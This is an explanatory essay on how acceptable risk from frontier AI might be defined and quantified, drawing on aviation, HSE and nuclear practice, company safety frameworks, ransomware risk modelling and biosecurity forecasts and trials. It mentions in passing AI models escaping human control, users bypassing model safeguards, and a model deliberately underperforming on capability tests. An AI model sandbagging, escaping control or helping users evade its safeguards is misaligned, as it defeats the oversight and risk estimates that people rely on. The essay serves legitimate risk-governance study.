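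*1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour*

The figure of 100 was an assumption, but the limit has lasted because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe. Other requirements have always applied alongside it. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a manufacturer can't rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

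Britain's scheme covers many industries. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish tolerable levels of risk, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions:

- A risk is unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000.
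- A risk is broadly acceptable if the yearly chance of death is below one in a million.
- A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because the operator must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose a filter costs an AI developer $3 million a year and prevents $2.5 million of expected damage. An ordinary comparison would not justify the filter, but the British test would probably require it. In practice, this duty usually affects operators more than the upper limits on risk do, because few industries come near those limits. In British construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000 a year.

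HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. At a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance of happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion is based on the risk at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. The criterion therefore rests on a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards.

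AI developers can't simply copy the limits on individual risk, because a limit for frontier AI also has to cover the total number of deaths. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by it each year, the plant kills one person a century on average. If an AI model exposes all 8 billion people on Earth to the same risk, it kills 8,000 a year on average. Under a limit on individual risk alone, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would also count as broadly acceptable, because each person's risk would be only one in a million.

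### Why not decide by risk alone?

These industries use risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of a harm. Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle, because people care about a capability only for the harm it might cause. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. They also leave engineers free to find better safeguards.

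The main argument against relying on strict risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate, which is easy to do when so much depends on judgement. Capability tests are less uncertain, but they measure only part of the risk.

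Koessler and colleagues propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. This level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it to decide whether to proceed. Nuclear engineers similarly use core damage as a stand-in for deaths. Until risk estimates improve, they would be one consideration among several, both in setting the capability threshold and in deciding whether to proceed.

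One objection to capability thresholds is that they only move the unreliable estimate to an earlier stage. Suppose the limit for one model is a 2 in a million yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and one group a year seriously tries to use the model for such an attack. In a trial, 100 volunteers attempt a key laboratory step with the model's help and all fail. Statistically, their true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To meet the limit, analysts would have to show that the chance of completing all the other steps is below about 1 in 15,000, or 1 in 150,000 if ten groups try each year. The trial doesn't measure that chance, so setting the capability threshold requires the same guesses as estimating the risk directly.

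Under the proposal, analysts can still make the estimate before the company has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can dispute the assumed number of attackers separately from the test result. Once the capability threshold is set, testers can check models against it repeatedly without having to justify it again. But it will go out of date if attackers become more numerous or defences improve, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues would also compare the estimated risk directly with the risk threshold.

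A more serious weakness is how much discretion the proposal leaves to companies. A company that learns its capability threshold allows too much risk may keep the threshold anyway if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. At present, a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust the estimate. The proposal's own suggestions offer a partial remedy. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company could be required to notify its board or the regulator, obtain permission, or run more tests with outsiders. An estimate too unreliable to justify banning a model may still justify having someone else review it.

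Later work has mostly tried to make the link between capabilities and harm more explicit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It recommends numerical tiers of risk where analysts can estimate probabilities, with cyberattacks as the most promising case because organisations already record many incidents. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, tiers should describe scenarios, with the full harm in the top tier and partial versions of it in lower tiers, and capability tiers should be a last resort. The paper also recommends that public bodies such as AI security institutes supply information about attackers, which would help with the scattered knowledge that Koessler and colleagues describe.

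Ziosi and colleagues add that a capability threshold isn't tied to a particular harm, so it gives little guidance on how strong a safeguard must be. It also works poorly for harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. The EU's Code adopts only part of the two-step approach. Companies must set capability tiers but don't have to set a risk threshold first.

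### Sharing one limit among developers

A limit for society as a whole has to reach individual decisions somehow. Suppose a regulator allows AI to create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills about 1,000 people. Ten developers each have five models in use. With equal shares:

*limit per developer = 1 in 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1 in 100,000 per year*

*limit per model = 1 in 100,000 ÷ 5 = 2 in a million per year*

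A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would carry 5,000 times its share of the acceptable risk. These figures are invented, but British officials used the same method for Concorde.

Adding the shares doesn't underestimate the risk from individual models, even if they tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one of 50 events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. But the sum omits risks that arise only when models are used together, such as when an attacker plans with one company's model and writes code with another's. Someone would have to estimate those risks separately and reserve part of the limit for them.

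The number of models also changes. If ten more developers each release five models, every share falls to 1 in a million, and models that met the old limit may exceed the new one. The regulator could reserve part of the total for newcomers or give larger shares to more useful models. A company can do neither alone, because it doesn't control how many competitors it has.

A risk limit for each model fits the way companies make decisions, since they usually test and release one model at a time, and an official can check compliance against one report. But a company can increase the total risk it is allowed by releasing more models, or even by splitting one model into two products. Some risks also come from the company more than from any one model, such as poor security that exposes the weights of all its models to theft.

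A limit per company covers these cases and lets the company accept more risk from one model and less from another. The FAA made a similar change for rocket launches when it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, the drawback is that a company-wide limit doesn't determine which model to withdraw when the company exceeds it. Giving every company the same limit would also allow a company with one modest model as much risk as a company with five powerful ones.

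The two could work together, with a regulator setting each company's total acceptable risk and the company publishing how it divides that total among its models. At present nobody adds up the risks. Caputo and colleagues note that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns one company's process at a time. Ziosi and colleagues find that even individual companies tend to judge each type of risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often don't explain how to combine them.

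### Should the limit tighten as deaths grow?

The example so far has a limit for about 1,000 deaths. For larger disasters, the regulator could keep the same probability, reduce it in proportion to the number of deaths, or reduce it faster. The Dutch nuclear regulator reduces it with the square of the number. It allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Applied to the share of 2 in a million per model, the three rules give these yearly limits:

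| Deaths in one event | Same limit at every size | Limit falls in proportion | Limit falls with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 10,000 | 2 in a million | 2 in 10 million | 2 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | 2 in a million | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1 million | 2 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |

Keeping the same limit is hard to defend, because it allows events that kill a million people as often as events that kill 1,000. A proportional limit gives every death equal weight, so society as a whole accepts an average of 0.1 deaths a year from events of each size. The squared rule gives extra weight to deaths that happen together.

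There are good reasons to give large disasters some extra weight. A very large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths that the first estimate may have left out, and a society may never recover from the worst ones. But a strong preference for avoiding large disasters can take money away from preventing small accidents that kill more people over time. In 1980, a committee advising the NRC suggested a milder rule that raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

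The steeper rules also produce limits that no current method can check. No developer has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 2 in a trillion from one of 2 in a million. Limits in that range serve mainly as instructions to rule out whole routes to disaster, much as aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

### Absolute or marginal risk

Acceptable risk can be defined by an absolute limit on the total risk of a harm or by a marginal limit on the risk that a model adds. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers before language models existed, and it would make little sense to forbid a model because of attacks that would have happened without it. For such harms, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal limit, stated as a number of additional deaths or dollars of damage. A percentage would be misleading because a 5 percent rise in deaths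 from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract, so the two limits are the same.

Limits on the risk a model adds become dangerous when the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 3 in 10,000 if attackers can use either of two equally capable models. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, because attackers could use the other one, even though the two models together have tripled the risk. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that each company will behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

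European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This rule works if the existing systems are acceptably safe and stay roughly the same. But frontier models change every few months, so small increases in risk could add up under such a rule.

Comparing risk with a fixed baseline from before AI spread would avoid most of this. But that baseline becomes harder to estimate over time, because people have to imagine what attackers would be doing without AI. An absolute limit on risk to society would then serve as a check, since it doesn't depend on that estimate. It would be a poor test for a single company, which can't control how many criminals there are.

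### Whether benefits count

A model might help terrorists slightly and also help researchers find a cure for a common disease. If the risk limit ignores benefits, a regulator could block a model that would save more lives than it endangers. HSE makes this point about electricity, which gives each person in Britain roughly a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death but saves many more lives than it takes.

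Counting benefits is difficult because the people who gain may not be the people at risk, and a company has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its own product. Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death by using airlines' revenue as a measure of the value of flying. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work as a measure for AI, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue. Caputo and colleagues also want decision-makers to consider benefits, but think that measurement has to improve first.

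The British scheme offers a workable compromise. Benefits can justify a risk in the middle region but not one above the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators should consider benefits when they first choose the limit. A society that expects a great deal from AI could then openly accept a higher risk from it than from, say, chemical plants. The compromise prevents a company from raising the limit for one model because it is excited about what the model can do.

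### How large a safety margin

If a developer's risk estimate could be ten times too low and the limit is 2 in a million, the estimate has to be below 2 in 10 million. Capability limits need a similar margin. If better tools could raise a model's score on a dangerous task by 15 percentage points, from 40 to 55 percent, a developer whose limit is 50 percent has to act at about 35 percent.

Koessler and colleagues suggest larger safety margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. However, a large margin delays useful models that were in fact safe, and analysts can build caution into the estimate without readers noticing. If they double the probability of each of five steps to be cautious, the final figure is already 32 times higher. Adding another factor of ten could block almost any model. It is clearer to use the most realistic estimate for each step and then apply one visible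 margin at the end.

Nobody has a formula for how large a safety margin should be. One sensible basis is past error, such as how much a company's earlier models improved after it had finished testing them. For new aircraft systems, the FAA says that a manufacturer that can't confirm an important assumption should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, and may relax it later if data from real flights support doing so. An AI company could likewise start with a wide margin and narrow it as evidence comes in, but Ziosi and colleagues report that company frameworks often leave safety margins out.

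### How companies write and rewrite thresholds

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, and nine of these contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Nine of the frameworks gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

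Most of these thresholds are described in words. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework has one threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and a higher one for substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

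Companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, which prevents gradual drift. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a plain reading, a model can't do this if a competitor's model offers the same help.

If a company defines acceptable risk with words such as "meaningful" and "significantly," it can decide what counts after it has seen the test results. For example, if novices complete 20 percent of a task without the model and 30 percent with it, one reader could call the difference meaningful and another small. Using a benchmark score as the threshold removes that freedom, but the benchmark may measure the wrong skill.

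All twelve frameworks allow for revision, and some revision is unavoidable. For example, a signatory of the EU's Code has to write a new tier once its model passes the highest one. Testers also discover that a benchmark was too easy, or that a task they thought crucial doesn't stop attackers. But a company usually learns these things when its models are close to the threshold, which is also when a looser threshold would benefit it most.

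OpenAI's framework shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a change to a company's risk levels. The company found its o1-preview model had reached a "medium" threshold for biology. In February 2025 it described its deep research tool, tested without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Version 2 of the framework, released that April, has two levels, High and Critical. Help for novices still triggers the High level, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed its limit. But readers can no longer place a new model on the scale the company used for o1-preview.

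A company has considerable legal freedom to change its risk framework. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that loosens a threshold before a model crosses it has probably not broken its own framework. In the EU, the company must also persuade the AI Office that the risk is acceptable under the new tiers.

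A risk threshold, even an imprecise one, would help most when a company wants to loosen its capability threshold. Suppose a company has said that its capability threshold keeps the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below 2 in a million. If it later wants to allow a more capable model, it has to either explain why the risk is still below that figure, perhaps because new safeguards block most attempts, or admit that it now accepts more risk. Without the figure, it can present a higher tolerance for danger as a technical correction. A company could also apply a new threshold only to models it hasn't started training, and report the current model's results under both the old wording and the new.

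## How is AI risk turned into numbers?

To compare a risk with a limit of, say, 2 in a million a year, a developer needs an estimate of the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but a disaster that has never happened has no past cases to count. Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of such disasters by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. Analysts of AI risk have adopted this method and face some of the same difficulties.

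### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures to its possible causes. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the event tree's branches, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains.

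Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. Two emergency pumps stand ready, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing to start. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 0.25 percent of the time. They also share a power supply, which fails 0.75 percent of the time and stops them both. Together these causes give a 1 percent chance of losing emergency cooling. If the building around the reactor then leaks in one case out of ten, the chance of a radioactive release is:

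*1 in 1,000 × 1 in 100 × 1 in 10 = 1 in a million per year*

The engineers can work this out without having seen a release. They can also see what to fix. A third pump would barely help, because the power supply could still fail, and the chance of losing cooling would only drop to about 0.76 percent. A backup power supply would help far more. But their estimate is too low if they have missed a shared cause, such as an earthquake that breaks the pipe and the pumps together.

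The first large study of this kind began in March 1972. The US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The work took three years and cost $3 million. Engineers usually call the resulting Reactor Safety Study by its report number, WASH-1400.

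The study estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The team had limited data, but its executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified, as the NRC now acknowledges in its history of the study. Some officials had wanted to use the results to prove that reactors were safe.

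Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its September 1978 report, the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC. Lewis later said in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the group had no reason to think the study had set the risk too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

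That criticism matters to decision-makers. If the figure of 1 in 20,000 is right to within a factor of two, the true risk is at most 1 in 10,000, the benchmark the NRC later adopted. If it is only right to within a factor of ten, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 2,000, five times the benchmark.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, thought Lewis had gone too far. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably too pessimistic. The NRC (1979) accepted the method's value and supported its wider use in regulation, with more detailed guidance for staff. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a stuck valve and partly melted. WASH-1400 had found that a small leak was more likely than a large break to cause a loss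 of coolant, so its ranking of dangers was useful even though its totals were disputed.

Rasmussen's team had an advantage that AI analysts lack. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and unlike criminals, they don't adapt to get around a safety system.

### The method applied to AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published procedure for quantifying AI risk. The team, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, designed it for the four risks that must be assessed under the EU's Code, but has so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The procedure has six steps, and one of the team's cyber scenarios shows how they work.

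The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep those that are plausible, resemble past attacks and describe something AI could help carry out, which leaves nine. In one, criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the companies' computers and demand a ransom. This method favours familiar crimes and would probably miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm, although the analysts consider such cases a small part of the risk over the next year.

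The next step is to break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate. For ransomware these are the same four as in the phishing example, from the number of attackers to the damage per success. The chance of success needs further division, because AI might help a gang get into a network without helping it find the backups. The team uses the 14 stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and leaves out those a scenario doesn't need. An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so the analysts multiply the probabilities, each on the assumption that the previous stage has succeeded. Where a gang has two independent ways to complete a stage, with chances *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is:

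*1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)*

If attackers try two independent ways to complete a stage of an attack, and each works 30 percent of the time, the stage succeeds 51 percent of the time. Analysts normally add a small probability for ways that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity, which makes their estimates too low if attackers find an unlisted way.

Dividing an attack into more stages doesn't always improve the estimate. An expert may find it easier to judge one narrow stage than a whole attack, but a model with many narrow stages can leave out routes that the expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different stages, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

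In the third step, the analysts estimate each factor without AI. This baseline is harder to establish than it sounds, because gangs don't publish their staff numbers or their failures. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started from an estimate of 700 crews that rent ransomware from larger criminal groups. They assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40 percent of those attacked companies of the right size, and that 40 percent of the remainder both stole and encrypted data. About 29 percent of ransomware attacks start with a software flaw, which left roughly ten gangs. With less and more generous assumptions, the answer was anywhere from 1 to 40. They then estimated 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4 percent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage:

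*10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year*

An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether the review would catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and large deliberate errors are easier to spot than honest ones. A specialist who starts from a finished model may also stay too close to its numbers.

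The fourth step is to find measurements of AI models relevant to each factor. The team uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without AI, provides better evidence, but it costs far more and covers only the models in the experiment. Benchmarks can be a poor fit for the factor. The team had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so it used Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files.

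### Asking experts

There is no data linking benchmark scores to the number of ransomware attacks, so in the fifth step the analysts ask experts. They pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask the experts to imagine that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten). The experts then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to get into a company's network.

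The IDEA protocol is a form of expert elicitation that aims to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again on their own. Stating the range before the confidence helps because people asked for a range they are, say, 90 percent sure of tend to make it too narrow.

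Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons and ranges. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

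The last step combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's high estimate of attackers is multiplied by the same pessimist's high estimate of damage. The result is a spread of possible totals, with more likely totals appearing more often.

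### What ranges do to an answer

An invented example shows why the spread matters. Ten criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year on regional banks. Without AI, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage:

*10 × 2 × 5% × $20 million = $20 million a year*

With AI, each group makes three attempts and 10 percent succeed:

*10 × 3 × 10% × $20 million = $60 million a year*

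Adding one attempt per group and raising the chance of success by five percentage points tripled the damage. But nobody knows these inputs exactly. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that each one lies in the range below.

| Factor, with AI | Single value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Attempts per group each year | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 4% to 25% |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $5 million to $80 million |

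Multiplying the four lowest values gives $1.5 million a year and multiplying the four highest gives $2.4 billion, even though no single range looks absurdly wide. All four factors are unlikely to be at an extreme together if they vary independently. Drawing each one separately from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a 90 percent range of about $9 million to $410 million. The average result is about $120 million, twice the single-value estimate, because a few very high results pull it up.

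The factors may not be independent. An AI model that makes attacks more likely to succeed would probably attract more groups, so higher values would tend to occur together. If all four factors always rose and fell together, the 90 percent range would widen to the full $1.5 million to $2.4 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

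The ranges also help an analyst decide what to research. Knowing the damage per attack exactly would narrow the range for the total to between about $16 million and $230 million. Knowing the exact number of groups would narrow it only to between about $10 million and $360 million. Research money would therefore be better spent on estimating the damage per attack.

Estimates of how many times AI multiplies a risk are less uncertain than estimates of the total risk. In this example, AI doesn't change the number of groups or the damage per attack, so neither affects the multiple. If the analyst also knew the number of attempts and the success rate without AI, the 90 percent range would run from roughly no change to a risk nine and a half times as large. That is still wide, but the top of the range is only ten times the bottom, compared with nearly fifty times for the total.

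### Results for cyberattacks

The real ransomware model produced a wider range than the invented one. Murray and colleagues report that, with the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave yearly damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion once the lowest and highest 5 percent of results are left out. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom. For an AI model that could solve every task in the benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

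AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts expected AI to write personalised emails and research the victims. No single factor explained most of the change across the scenarios. AI sometimes increased the number of attackers and sometimes made each attack more effective or more damaging.

Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That might be true, but the fall is partly an artefact of the ranges they gave, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some very high values and lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final figures might conclude that AI had made large companies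 safer.

In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, with an average difference of under 6 percent. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the other can.

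The human experts made odd judgements too. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. With nine experts, one such answer can noticeably change the result.

The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise its estimate of the risk. The team justifies the first by pointing out that determined users can get around most safeguards, and proposes adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If only one attacker in four could get past a developer's safeguards, for instance, the added risk might fall by about three quarters. A developer that wants its safeguards included in the estimate would need evidence of what share of attackers they stop.

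### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Analysts have hardly any past biological attacks from which to build a baseline. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines attacks by individuals or very small groups. To turn test results into risk estimates, it recommends using words for the detail that security specialists can add and numbers for the overall uncertainty.

One way is to ask people for the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

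The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against users who try to bypass their restrictions, and major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

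A government could use these forecasts, taken at face value, to estimate how many deaths those safeguards would prevent. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, an annual chance of 1.25 percent would mean 1,250 deaths a year on average, and a chance of 0.4 percent would mean 400. The safeguards would then prevent an average of 850 deaths a year, or more if epidemics were larger. The government could compare this with the cost of screening DNA orders.

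There is good reason to doubt the forecasts. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the median expert's reasoning, the risk should then have been about 1.5 percent. Yet in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a different panel of 77 forecasters, asked at least four months later about a slightly more broadly defined event, again gave a median of 0.3 percent. The second panel may have included more sceptics, and some of its members may not have known about o3's result. People may also give a high number when they imagine a striking capability and a lower one once it exists and the world looks much the same.

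The median also does not show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the second panel, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can test one part of that disagreement, which is whether AI can give a beginner practical laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instructions in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence,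 using a kind of virus that isn't known to cause disease.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The results are statistically compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. For growing human cells, the success rate was 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker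 evidence than a test planned in advance.

The AI models had done well on written biology tests, but participants struggled to get reliable help with harder tasks. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

A risk model could use the trial to estimate one input, the chance that a beginner with a well-stocked laboratory completes certain steps in eight weeks. The upper estimate of 2.6 suggests that AI models of mid-2025 did not make typical laboratory tasks five or ten times easier for beginners. It doesn't rule out a larger effect on trained biologists, on people with more time, or from newer models. The trial also didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could obtain dangerous materials and a laboratory, or how far a virus would spread. It provides no evidence about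 safeguards, because the filters were off.

The epidemic forecasts cover factors the trial could not, including motives and the spread of disease, which nobody can test in a realistic experiment. But an analyst can't work out any one factor from a single probability for the whole chain. An expert who answers 1.5 percent might expect either many more attempts or a higher chance of success, and the developer would need different safeguards in each case. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents, so an analyst can't use the 0.3 percent as a baseline for terrorism.

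Parry and colleagues connected the two kinds of evidence by asking their panel to predict the trial's results. The median forecast success rates were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent. So experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory, and adjusting all their estimates up or down would not correct both errors.

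Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The researchers then asked about a future trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. This fivefold difference raised the median estimate of outbreak risk to only 0.7 percent, presumably because forecasters saw other obstacles between laboratory skill and an epidemic. A risk model needs this kind of link between trial results and outbreak risk, and researchers can revise it when they repeat the trial.

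### How far to trust the numbers

The strongest argument for the method is that it exposes assumptions. If a developer publishes an estimate based on ten gangs, a critic can argue that there are 40 and work out that the baseline would be four times higher. Numerical predictions can also be checked against later events. If a model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware damage by ten and the yearly damage doesn't rise, the analysts know they have to revise the model. Even then, the cause of the error may be hard to find, because attackers, defences and AI models all change at the same time.

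Some comparisons between a risk estimate and a limit hold even if the estimate is far off. The first epidemic panel's estimates imply that AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If that figure were 100 times too high, the added risk would still be about 1 in 8,000 a year, which is more than regulators of older industries accept for accidents with far fewer deaths. An error that large would make the comparison useless if the estimate were close to the limit.

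This approach is particularly weak on the rarest and largest disasters. Murray and colleagues ask experts how uncertain they are about average damage, not how bad the worst attack could be. If one attack in 10,000 does $100 billion of damage and the rest do $1 million each, the true average is about $11 million, but an expert who has only seen ordinary attacks would probably say $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately, and a developer concerned with catastrophes would have to do so.

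Simulation can't correct an error shared by every estimate. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, its score will be too low, and so will every factor that depends on the score. The team expects this source of error to outweigh all the others. A range drawn from expert opinion also usually doesn't account for the chance that the whole risk model is wrong.

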